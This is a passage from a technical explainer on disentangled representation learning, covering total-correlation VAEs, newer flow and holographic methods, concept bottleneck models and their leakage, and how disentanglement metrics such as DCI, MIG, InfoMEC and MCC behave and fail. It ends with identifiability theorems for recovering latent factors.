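log [q(z|x) / p(z)] = log [q(z|x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / ∏ q(zⱼ)] + Σ log [q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ)],

because the intermediate terms cancel and the prior is a product, p(z) = ∏ p(zⱼ). Averaging both sides over images and their codes gives

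average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, so penalising it makes reconstructions worse. The middle term, the total correlation, is zero exactly when the latent variables are independent of each other across the dataset. Penalising the final sum keeps each latent variable's distribution close to the prior.

Total correlation can distinguish the two codes for size and colour. For codes with a limited set of values, it is the sum of the coordinates' separate uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty. In the aligned code, each coordinate has one bit of uncertainty and the pair has two, so the total correlation is zero. In the mixed code, each coordinate is 0 half the time and √2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each, so it has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The pair still has two bits, so the total correlation is 1.5 +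 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. A penalty on total correlation therefore favours the aligned code, even though both codes contain the same information and linear probes do equally well on both. This depends on the factors having only two values. If size and colour were normally distributed with equal variance, the mixed code would also have a total correlation of zero.

### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

If total correlation is what matters, the other two penalties can stay at their ordinary strength. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues both maximise

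E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − γ · (total correlation).

Chen and colleagues write this as a weight of β on total correlation and 1 on the other two terms, which is equivalent when γ = β − 1. Calculating total correlation exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset for every code, so the methods estimate it, each in a different way.

FactorVAE uses a second network, a discriminator:

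1. Encode a batch of images to get real codes.
2. Shuffle each latent variable separately across another batch of codes. This breaks any dependence between the latent variables.
3. Train the discriminator to output D(z), the probability that a code is real and not shuffled.
4. Estimate total correlation as the average of log [D(z) / (1 − D(z))] over the real codes.

For instance, shuffling the mixed code would produce the pair (√2, √2), which no object has, so a discriminator could easily classify it as shuffled. Kim and Mnih found that their discriminator always underestimated total correlation, but the true value still fell during training.

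β-TCVAE needs no second network. For a batch of M images from a dataset of N, it estimates the probability of the code zᵢ as

q(zᵢ) ≈ (1/NM) Σₖ q(zᵢ|xₖ),

where the sum runs over the batch. The batch always includes the image that produced zᵢ. A separately drawn batch would rarely contain it, and the estimate would then usually be far too small. The estimate is still biased, but it adds no settings that a researcher has to tune.

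On dSprites, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's own disentanglement score, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE at the same reconstruction error. Both methods captured position and size but did not reliably separate rotation from shape. On Shapes3D, the best runs of both methods got a perfect score, but across many random seeds both were less successful with shape and size. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty on mutual information from β-TCVAE made no significant difference, which supports their view that the weight on total correlation matters most.

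Low total correlation isn't enough for disentanglement, because latent variables that are pure noise are also independent. This is why Kim and Mnih compare methods at equal reconstruction error.

### Newer designs

By 2026, the best methods far outperformed these VAEs on the standard datasets. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn noise into an image by predicting, at each moment, which direction each part of the image's compressed code should move. A separate encoder summarises the image in 20 vectors, one for each potential factor, which guide the movement. At each location in the code, the method divides the predicted movement among the 20 vectors and penalises overlap between their shares.

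The table compares it with the older methods and with two based on diffusion, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The FactorVAE score is the one from Kim and Mnih. DCI-D measures the extent to which each part of the code helps predict only one factor. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Shapes3D, FactorVAE score | Shapes3D, DCI-D | MPI3D (simulated), FactorVAE score | MPI3D (simulated), DCI-D |
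|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.840 | 0.611 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.873 | 0.613 | 0.179 | 0.237 |
| EncDiff (diffusion) | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.872 | 0.685 |
| DyGA (diffusion) | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.627 |
| Flow matching | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.931 | 0.710 |

The flow-matching model keeps most of its improvement over the VAEs without the overlap penalty, still scoring 0.804 and 0.637 on MPI3D. The penalty couldn't separate every factor by itself, even in principle. The shares are never negative, so it reaches zero only if no two vectors influence the same location, but an object's shape and colour affect the same pixels. The model also starts from a pretrained image encoder, which the original VAEs did not have, and gives each factor a whole vector instead of a single axis.

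Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, also use vectors, but add them together into one code:

z = s₁ ⊗ v₁ + s₂ ⊗ v₂ + … + sₘ ⊗ vₘ.

Each sᵢ is a fixed random vector that labels a slot, such as "colour", and vᵢ is the slot's value, such as "red". Circular convolution, written ⊗, binds the two. Binding z with an approximate inverse of sᵢ recovers a noisy copy of vᵢ. A small network cleans up this copy, and the model then replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list of values before decoding. The other slots add noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio of each recovered value is only about 1/m. To limit this noise, the researchers used only 1.5 times as many slots as there were factors.

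These are averages over four datasets, where InfoM is a measure of the same property as DCI-D based on mutual information:

| Method | InfoM | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| QLAE | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Bound vectors | 0.68 | 0.67 |

VQ-VAE and QLAE are older autoencoders that also restrict the code to a learned list of values. This restriction (quantisation) accounts for most of the gain over β-VAE as measured by DCI-D, and binding adds a little more. But VQ-VAE is barely better than β-TCVAE as measured by InfoM, so how much quantisation appears to help depends on the score.

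In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) present a third design, which replaces the narrow code with a normalising flow, an invertible network whose code has as many numbers as the image. They add a penalty that pushes different latent variables to change the image in perpendicular directions. On photographs of faces, up to 150 of the learned features reappeared when they retrained the model from a different random start, compared with at most 16 for tuned versions of β-VAE and none for an ordinary flow. Features that reappear are not necessarily the factors that generated the photographs, though a feature that changes with every training run is very unlikely to be one.

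### Concept bottlenecks

None of these methods lets a researcher choose what the axes stand for. Koh and colleagues used labels to assign each axis a meaning in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their networks first predict named concepts from the image, such as whether bone spurs are present or what colour a bird's wing is. A second part, the head, then predicts the final label from the concept values alone.

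A probe can find a concept in a network's hidden states even if the network doesn't use it. A bottleneck model predicts the label only from its concept values, so a user can correct a wrong value and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections substantially improved accuracy, and that the models were about as accurate as ordinary networks even without them. If a network instead predicts the concepts as an additional output, correcting them has no effect on the label.

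There are three ways to train a bottleneck model. In independent training, the head learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of an already trained concept predictor. In joint training, the concept predictor and the head learn together from a combined loss.

### Leakage through the bottleneck

The concept values are usually probabilities, and a probability can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose that the only concept is size and the final label is colour, which is independent of size. The head should then be reduced to guessing, with a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. But joint training could arrive at these values for "large":

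| Object | Value for "large" |
|---|---|
| large red | 0.99 |
| large blue | 0.95 |
| small blue | 0.05 |
| small red | 0.01 |

The concept is always correct when rounded to yes or no, and its average loss is about 0.03. A nonlinear head can still recover the colour perfectly from the same number, because red objects have the more extreme values. Leaking the colour adds about 0.03 to the concept's part of the loss and reduces the other part by up to 0.69.

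Leakage also spoils corrections. If a user confirms that a large blue object is large by changing 0.95 to 1, the head will probably classify it as red. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how leakage leaves concepts that no longer mean what their names suggest and stops interventions on them from working as intended. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used tools that trace a prediction back to the input and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images.

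One remedy for leakage is independent training, because a head trained only on zeros and ones can't learn to infer colour from the difference between 0.95 and 0.99. Sequential training is less safe. It doesn't reward the concept predictor for leaking colour, but the predictor's outputs may happen to be closer to 0 or 1 for red objects, and the head can learn to use that difference. Rounding the concept values to 0 or 1 also removes this signal.

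These remedies can lower accuracy when the named concepts don't contain everything the label depends on. One response is to add concepts. To avoid labeling them by hand, label-free versions have a language model propose concepts and use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to score each image for them. Another response is to let information that the concepts don't capture pass through the bottleneck, an approach that *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. The named concepts are then no longer guaranteed to explain the prediction. Stochastic bottleneck models instead represent the correlations between concepts, so that correcting one can also improve the estimates of others.

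### Concept whitening

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, gives named concepts their own axes without forcing the whole prediction through them. It replaces a normalisation layer inside an image classifier with

h′ = QᵀW(h − μ), with W = Σₕ^(−1/2).

W is the same rescaling as in LEACE. It makes the coordinates uncorrelated, and they stay uncorrelated under any rotation Q, so the researchers can choose Q freely. They pick the rotation that gives example images of each concept the highest average value on that concept's axis, and update it as the classifier trains.

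The mixed code for size and colour shows why labels help. Its coordinates are already uncorrelated and have equal variance, so whitening alone changes nothing. But labels identify the large objects, whose average code is (1, 1)/√2, and rotating the first axis to point in that direction gives size its own axis.

Correlated concepts are harder to separate because whitening makes the axes uncorrelated. If beds appear mostly in bedrooms, for example, the axes for "bed" and "bedroom" can't both follow their concepts exactly. The layer's other axes also carry information to the rest of the network, so a prediction may not depend on the named concepts at all.

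## How disentanglement is measured

The tables in the previous section ranked methods by scores such as DCI-D and InfoM. Most of these scores start with probes that predict each known factor from the code. The way a linear probe spreads its weight over the axes can show whether a factor has its own axis, which the probe's accuracy can't show.

### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

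Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, turned this idea into three scores, together known as DCI. For each factor, they train a predictor that also reports how important each axis was. It can be a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (the lasso) or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of axis i for predicting factor j, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. With K factors and m axes, the scores for a single axis and a single factor are

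Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ,

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_m Rᵢⱼ.

The disentanglement of axis i, Dᵢ, is 1 if the axis matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. If the factors are size and colour, an axis with 90% of its importance on size and 10% on colour gets 0.53. The overall score D (also written DCI-D) weights each axis by its share of the total importance, so unused axes don't count. The completeness of factor j, Cⱼ, is 1 if the factor's predictor uses only one axis and 0 if it uses all of them equally, and C is the average over factors. Informativeness, I, is 1 minus the average prediction error.

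The choice of predictor can greatly change the score. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) scored several codes for the real photographs in MPI3D. The code of a β-VAE had a D of 0.46 with neural networks as predictors and 0.39 with random forests. The raw pixels had a D of 0.22 with neural networks but 0.84 with random forests, which made them look more than twice as disentangled as the β-VAE. The forests may have relied on pixels that show little besides, say, the background colour. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same predictor. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), for example, uses gradient-boosted trees with 10,000 training images and 5,000 test images.

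DCI-ES also adds a score for how simple a predictor can be. The researchers train predictors of increasing capacity, from κ₁ to κ_T, and plot the test loss against capacity. Explicitness is

E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)],

where A is the area between this curve and its lowest point, ℓ_b is the loss from guessing and ℓ* is the best possible loss. E is 1 if the simplest predictor already does as well as any other, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as capacity grows. I measures how much information about the factors the best predictor can extract, and E how little capacity it needs to do so.

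### Scores that compare single axes with single factors

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced together with β-TCVAE, doesn't need a trained predictor. For each factor, it takes the axis with the most mutual information about the factor and the runner-up:

MIG = average over factors of (I₁ − I₂) / H.

I₁ and I₂ are the two axes' mutual information with the factor, and H is the factor's entropy. A small gap means that several axes share the information, or that no axis has much of it.

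The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different axis and averages the absolute correlations, using the pairing π with the highest total:

MCC = (1/K) max over π of Σⱼ |corr(factor j, axis π(j))|.

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, proposed InfoMEC, a set of three scores meant to fix weaknesses of both DCI and MIG. DCI trains its predictors on all axes at once, so its values depend on settings like the depth of the trees. InfoMEC instead measures the mutual information between one factor and one axis at a time, as a share of the factor's entropy. For modularity, which corresponds to D, it divides each axis's largest share by the sum of its shares:

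InfoM = (average over axes of [largest share / sum of shares] − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

The ratio depends on every factor's share, whereas a gap depends only on the two largest. If one axis has shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0 for four factors, and another has 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the gap is 0.4 for both, but the ratio is 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Compactness (InfoC) applies the same formula to each factor's shares across the axes. Explicitness (InfoE) is the fraction of the loss that a linear probe removes, which for numerical factors is R². Across the models and datasets that Hsu and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between InfoMEC and DCI was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness.

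To compute the FactorVAE score of Kim and Mnih, researchers fix one factor, vary the others, and note which axis varies least relative to its usual range. They then assign each axis to the factor for which it was most often the steadiest, and the score is the share of cases that this rule gets right. For the older score of Higgins and colleagues, they train a linear classifier, which can combine several axes, to predict the fixed factor from the differences between pairs of codes. *Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) compared the scores on hand-built codes. A rotated code, in which no factor had its own axis, had a Higgins score of 0.96 but a FactorVAE score of 0.34, about the same as a constant code (0.33), and a MIG of 0.17.

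### Scoring the size and colour codes

In the aligned code (s, c), each factor has its own axis, and all these scores are 1. In the mixed code, ((s + c)/√2, (s − c)/√2), the readouts for size and colour both give the two axes weights of equal magnitude. All four importances are therefore ½, and for each axis

D = 1 + ½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½ = 0.

C is 0 for the same reason. Both readouts are exact, so I = 1, and they are linear, so E = 1 when the simplest predictor is linear.

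Each coordinate of the mixed code determines size for only half the objects, so each has half a bit of information about size, and the gap between them is 0. Each coordinate's correlation with each factor is 1/√2 in absolute value, so the MCC is 0.71.

The table also includes a code that stores the size twice, with its importance for size split equally between the two copies:

| Score | Aligned code (s, c) | Mixed code | Duplicated code (s, s, c) |
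|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement, D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Completeness, C | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness, I | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explicitness, E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| InfoM | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| InfoC | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

An MCC of 0.71 is the lowest value that any rotation of these two factors can produce, so it does not indicate partial success. Mixing four independent factors evenly would lower the MCC to 0.5.

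The duplicated code shows that MIG measures compactness, although researchers often report it as a measure of disentanglement in general. Each of the three axes depends on only one factor, but the two copies of size have the same mutual information with size, so the gap for size is 0. The completeness score for a code like this depends on the predictor. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of metrics, found that completeness was perfect with the lasso, because the lasso used only one copy of a duplicated axis.

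Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues proved what the scores imply about how well a code recovers the factors. The code must have as many axes as there are factors, the simplest predictor must be linear, and an importance must be zero only if the predictor really ignores that axis. Then:

- If I and E are 1, the code equals the factors up to an invertible linear map. The mixed code is an example.
- If D, C and I are 1, each axis is an invertible function of one factor, and only the order of the axes is unknown. An axis could store the cube of an object's size, for instance.
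- If all four are 1, the code equals the factors up to reordering and rescaling.

High accuracy from a linear probe supports only the claim that the hidden states encode the underlying factors up to a linear map. To claim more, a researcher also needs the disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) scores.

### Correlated, missing and redundant factors

These results assume that the scores are exact, but in practice the scores can be badly wrong. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, made synthetic encoders by applying known transformations to known factors, so a misleading score could not be due to poor training. Every metric they tested failed in at least one common setting. MCC's failures are especially relevant to theoretical work, because MCC appeared in 25 of the 62 papers they reviewed on recovering hidden factors, more than any other metric. R² appeared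 in nine and DCI in two.

MCC can be too high when the factors are correlated. For example, the code (s + c/2, c + s/2) mixes size s and colour c. Its MCC is 0.89 if the factors are independent, but 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, because almost all large objects are then red and any such mixture correlates strongly with either factor. Joshi and colleagues found values of up to 0.97 for linearly mixed codes. But correlation doesn't always raise the score. It lowers the MCC of the rotated code from the table from 0.71 to 0.60 when the correlation is 0.9, because one axis of that code stores the difference between size and colour.

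D has the opposite problem. It was close to zero even for moderately mixed codes, so it hardly distinguished them from codes that had lost the factors. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors, but R² can't distinguish the aligned code from the mixed one, so it doesn't help researchers interested in axes. Researchers who generate their own data can instead compute the scores on a balanced test set in which the factors are independent, even if the factors were correlated in the training data.

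A code can also get a perfect score after losing most of the factors. Joshi and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a large sample, D can still be 1 when nine of ten independent factors are missing, because a missing factor has no importance on any axis and so drops out of the weighted average. In their experiment with 1,000 samples, D fell as they removed factors, possibly because tree-based predictors assign importances even when they predict nothing. The MCC stayed at 1 with a single factor left because it scored only the matched pairs. R² fell to about the share of factors that remained, so informativeness can reveal the loss.

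A code can omit a factor without losing information if the factors it stores determine the missing one. In an electrical circuit, for example, a resistor's temperature determines its resistance, and the resistance and current together determine the voltage. A code that stores only temperature and current is therefore enough to recover all four quantities. R² and D accounted for this redundancy when a factor was a function of one other factor, but no metric did when it depended on two others jointly.

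### More axes than factors, and too few samples

Extra axes can make the scores too low or too high. A code that stores the sine and cosine of each factor keeps all the information and doesn't mix factors, but no single axis follows a factor closely, so the MCC was about 0.85. It fell to about 0.65 when the code spread each factor over ten axes. For linearly mixed codes, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many axes as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although the factors were still mixed. Codes that deliberately give each factor several axes can be scored by groups of axes instead. *GDLAM* (2026) pools the mutual information within each group before computing a modularity score.

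MCC also rises by chance when a code has many axes and the sample is small. Suppose the code is pure noise. The correlation between an axis and a factor in n samples is then roughly normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. But MCC searches for the best match for each factor, and the largest of m such correlations is about

√(2 ln m / n).

With 10 axes and 20 samples, the formula gives 0.48. Joshi and colleagues measured a higher score, 0.83, for noise with as many axes as factors and twice as many samples as axes. They studied at most 20 factors, so they had at most 40 samples in this case, and the formula's values are too low with that few.

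They conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever there is more than one axis for every ten samples. Their formula doesn't support such a general rule, because it includes only the logarithm of the number of axes. With 1,000 axes and 2,000 samples, the ratio is the same as with 10 and 20, but the formula gives only 0.08. For a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates and 500 samples, it gives 0.18, which is enough to distort a comparison but far from a perfect score. A safer check is to score a random code with the same number of axes, factors and samples.

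R² stayed near zero on noise because it is computed from predictions on held-out data. D rose moderately when samples were scarce. Chance levels also vary among other metrics. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) excludes an older modularity score from its main ranking because the score's chance level is high.

### Two metrics that rank the same models differently

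Galperin and Köthe compared two versions of their normalising flow, with weaker and stronger penalties on overlapping features, with four kinds of VAE. AnnealedVAE is the version of β-VAE in which Burgess and colleagues gradually raised the code's capacity. These are the average scores on Shapes3D:

| Model | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| AnnealedVAE | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| β-VAE | 0.22 | 0.25 |
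| Flow, weaker penalty | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Flow, stronger penalty | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| FactorVAE | 0.13 | 0.14 |

AnnealedVAE ranks first on MIG and second to last on DCI, while the flow with the stronger penalty has the reverse ranking. The standard deviations for these two models were at most 0.03, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

A more likely explanation is that the scores measure different properties. Three of the six factors in Shapes3D are hues, which form a circle, so a code may need two axes to represent one smoothly. This lowers MIG even if neither axis encodes anything else, but it doesn't lower D. Hsu and colleagues found a similar trade-off on the same dataset. Their quantised autoencoder scored 0.95 for modularity (InfoM) and 0.55 for compactness (InfoC), compared with 0.61 and 0.62 for β-TCVAE. A code with more active axes than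 there are factors can't score perfectly on both. Hsu and colleagues prioritise modularity, which fits the usual definition of disentanglement.

### Which scores to report together

Because of these failures, a single number is hard to interpret. D or InfoM shows whether each axis is specific to one factor. C or InfoC shows whether factors are split over several axes, and I shows whether any factors are missing. The accuracy of a linear probe, or E, shows how much of the result does not depend on the choice of axes. Readers also need to know the type of predictor, the numbers of axes and samples, the strength of the correlations between factors, and the score of a random code.

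The most important score depends on what the code is for. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained simple predictors on 30 autoencoder codes for 14 new tasks. With linear predictors, E had a correlation of 0.96 with average performance, much stronger than for D or C. But the tasks were to predict weighted sums of the factors or whether one factor was above its median, so a code with a high E was almost certain to do well. Someone who wants to change one factor without affecting the others has more reason to look at D and C.

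These scores describe how the code depends on the factors, but not what happens when someone changes the code along one axis. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports high D, I and E for sparse autoencoders trained on language models' hidden states, but steering a single feature often changed several concepts.

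## Why data alone cannot fix the axes, and which assumptions can

Disentanglement scores compare a code with the true factors, which researchers usually know only if they generated the data themselves. For other data, a training method has to find the right axes without labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can do this in general without assumptions, known as inductive biases, about both the model and the data.

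### The impossibility theorem

Suppose that two independent factors z = (z₁, z₂), each with a standard normal distribution, determine every image through a generator g, so that x = g(z). Rotate the factors by 45 degrees to get z′ = Rz. Rotating a standard normal distribution doesn't change it, so the two coordinates of z′ are also independent and standard normal. Now define a second generator that first undoes the rotation:

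g′(z′) = g(R⁻¹z′) = g(z).

Both generators produce the same images with the same probabilities. A code that recovers z is disentangled if z are the true factors, but entangled if z′ are. We cannot tell from unlabelled images, however many we have, which factors are the true ones.

The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with continuous distributions. There are always infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor. The proof converts each factor to a standard normal variable, rotates the result and converts it back. For example, take two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, with values 0.50 and 0.84. The corresponding normal values are 0 and 1. Mixing these as in the mixed code for size and colour gives 0.71 and −0.71, which convert back to 0.76 and 0.24. The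 new coordinates are again independent and evenly spread, so a penalty on total correlation can't distinguish them from the original factors. (It could in the earlier example because size and colour had only two values each.)

A similar result was already known in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as voices recorded by several microphones. ICA works if the mixing is linear and at most one signal is normally distributed. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the signals are not identifiable when the mixing can be nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues added an explicit construction in which every new coordinate mixes all the factors.

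### Twelve thousand models

Real images have more structure than the theorem assumes, so a method could still work well in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models. They used six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a model trained with a poor setting often scored higher than one trained with a good setting.

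The good runs are also hard to recognise without labels, because none of the reconstruction error, the training objective and the total correlation was consistently related to the disentanglement scores. Copying the best settings from another dataset didn't help much. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one 59% of the time on the score used to choose the settings, and 55% of the time on a different score.

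Stronger penalties generally made the latent variables less correlated in the randomly drawn codes, as intended, but more correlated in the encoder's means, which researchers normally use as the representation. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples. All the models had the same architecture with ten latent variables, so the exact percentages apply only to this generation of VAEs.

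### Why β-VAEs often find sensible axes

Despite the theorem, β-VAEs often separate some factors quite well. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to the encoder's noise. A VAE adds noise to each latent variable independently, probably because this is easy to compute. Rotating the code would generally correlate the noise across latent variables, and the encoder can't produce correlated noise. The training objective therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though the standard normal prior is the same in every direction.

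In one of their examples, a linear decoder turns two latent variables, x and y, into three pixel values: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. If the noise has variances σₓ² and σᵧ², it adds an average squared error of

(4² + 3² + 5²)σₓ² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σᵧ² = 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ².

The KL term penalizes low noise, and a given penalty fixes the product σₓ²σᵧ², say at 1. The lowest possible error is then 2√(50 · 3) = 24.5, reached with much less noise on x than on y. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the coefficients from 50 and 3 to 30.5 and 22.5, which raises the lowest error to 52.4. Without noise, both codes would reconstruct the image equally well.

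The error is lowest when changing x and changing y move the image in perpendicular directions. In the example, another turn of about 5 degrees would achieve this and reduce the error to 23.2. Rolínek and colleagues proved a similar result for nonlinear decoders, assuming that the latent variables in use have little noise. But this mechanism can't separate factors whose effects are perpendicular and equally large, because every rotation of them gives the same error.

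When the researchers allowed correlated noise, a score similar to MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on dSprites, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, ran a stronger test. They replaced the independent noise with a normalising flow, which can give the noise a much more complicated shape, and kept the rest of the model and the objective the same. The more flexible encoder can match the prior better, so disentanglement should have improved if independence were all that mattered. Instead, it got worse on both datasets (averages over ten seeds):

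| Score | dSprites, β-VAE | dSprites, flexible noise | Shapes3D, β-VAE | Shapes3D, flexible noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI-D | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Simon and colleagues base their explanation on a proof in *Embrace the Gap* (2022) that independent noise favours perpendicular effects when the noise is very small. They also point out that ordinary normalising flows are pushed towards independent coordinates just as VAEs are, but usually don't disentangle. Total correlation still seems to matter once the noise is independent, since FactorVAE and β-TCVAE had higher DCI-D scores than β-VAE on both datasets.

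The evidence from image generators is mixed. In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained VAEs with three latent channels on natural images. One channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the red-green and blue-yellow contrasts, as the theory predicts. But an ordinary autoencoder learned the same axes, which independent noise can't explain. In the VAEs of generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, which have 4 to 32 channels, several channels shared the colour information. Such VAEs typically use a β around one millionth, so the KL penalty has little influence on them.

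### Assuming that factors have perpendicular effects

Simon and colleagues propose perpendicular effects as part of the definition of a factor. At every point, the changes in the image caused by two different factors must satisfy

(∂g/∂zᵢ) · (∂g/∂zⱼ) = 0.

They prove that if the factors are also independent and at most one is normally distributed, the data determine the factors up to their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each axis. A second theorem allows correlated factors, as long as every combination of their values is possible. Both theorems also require technical conditions, including one on how the perpendicular directions may turn from point to point. The results are consistent with the impossibility theorem because the assumption excludes most of the alternative generators that theorem relies on.

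The requirement that all combinations be possible is necessary because perpendicular effects alone don't determine the axes. For example, a ball's position on a rectangular field can be described by its horizontal and vertical coordinates or by its distance and angle from the centre. Both pairs have perpendicular effects, but only the first allows every combination, since the largest possible distance depends on the angle. On a ring-shaped track, the same requirement would select distance and angle instead.

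In simulations that met the assumptions, adding a penalty on non-perpendicular effects often let normalising flows recover the factors almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent. But researchers who don't know the factors can't check whether real data meet the assumptions, and some ordinary factors violate them. For example, a brighter lamp and lighter paint both brighten an object's pixels, so their effects overlap.

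### An auxiliary variable

Another solution is to record an auxiliary variable u, such as the time or a class label, with each input. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the distributions of the factors change with u, and that the factors are independent for any given value of u.

For example, suppose that size s and colour c are normally distributed. In the first half of a recording, size has variance 4 and colour has variance 1, and in the second half these are swapped. The mixed coordinates (s + c)/√2 and (s − c)/√2 have a covariance equal to half the difference between the two variances, which is 1.5 in the first half and −1.5 in the second. These cancel over the whole recording, so the mixed coordinates appear uncorrelated. But they are correlated within each half, so they are not independent and can't be the factors.

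Two halves are enough to rule out this rotation, but not every nonlinear mixture. If there are n factors and u changes k parameters of each one's distribution, the theorem requires at least nk + 1 suitably different values of u. For five factors whose means and variances both change, that is 11. In most cases, the data then determine the factors up to order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. But if the factors are normally distributed and only their means change, a rotation can leave them independent for every value of u, so the axes remain undetermined.

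In a simulation with five hidden signals and 40 time segments, the method reached a mean correlation coefficient above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the signals. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that the theorem also covered discrete data but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Researchers can check whether the data change with u, but they can't directly check whether the hidden factors are independent given u.

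### Pairs that differ in a few factors

Two nearby frames of a video usually share most factors. If only an object's size changes between them, one coordinate changes in the aligned code, while both change in the mixed code. Such pairs therefore contain information about the axes that single images lack.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that such pairs determine the factors up to order and rescaling, even if nobody knows which factors changed. The theorem assumes independent continuous factors, a smooth and invertible generator, and a known number of changed factors per pair. The pairs must also be varied enough that, for each factor, there are two pairs where it is the only factor unchanged in both.

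The training method itself doesn't need to know the number of changes:

1. Encode both images, which gives a distribution for each latent variable in each image.
2. Measure the KL divergence between the two distributions of each latent variable.
3. Treat a latent variable as unchanged if its divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences, and replace its two distributions with their average.
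4. Decode both images and train with the β-VAE objective.

The researchers trained over 15,000 models on five datasets, and those trained on pairs of images clearly outperformed those trained on single images. A β of 1 usually worked best, so the models no longer needed a stronger KL penalty. Models with low reconstruction error also tended to do better on later tasks, so the researchers could choose a model without labels for the factors.

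The method worked better when fewer factors changed. Partial knowledge could be harmful, as an older method given information about one changed factor did worse when others had changed too. The researchers made all the pairs by changing known factors, so the results don't show how often natural video meets the assumptions. People can often judge from how they collected the data whether only a few things changed, but it is harder to know whether every hidden factor varied in the required way.

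*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses what other kinds of partial supervision can guarantee, including labels for only some factors, pairs that match on a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor. These require more annotation because someone has to know which factor each label or pair concerns.

### Interventions and causal factors

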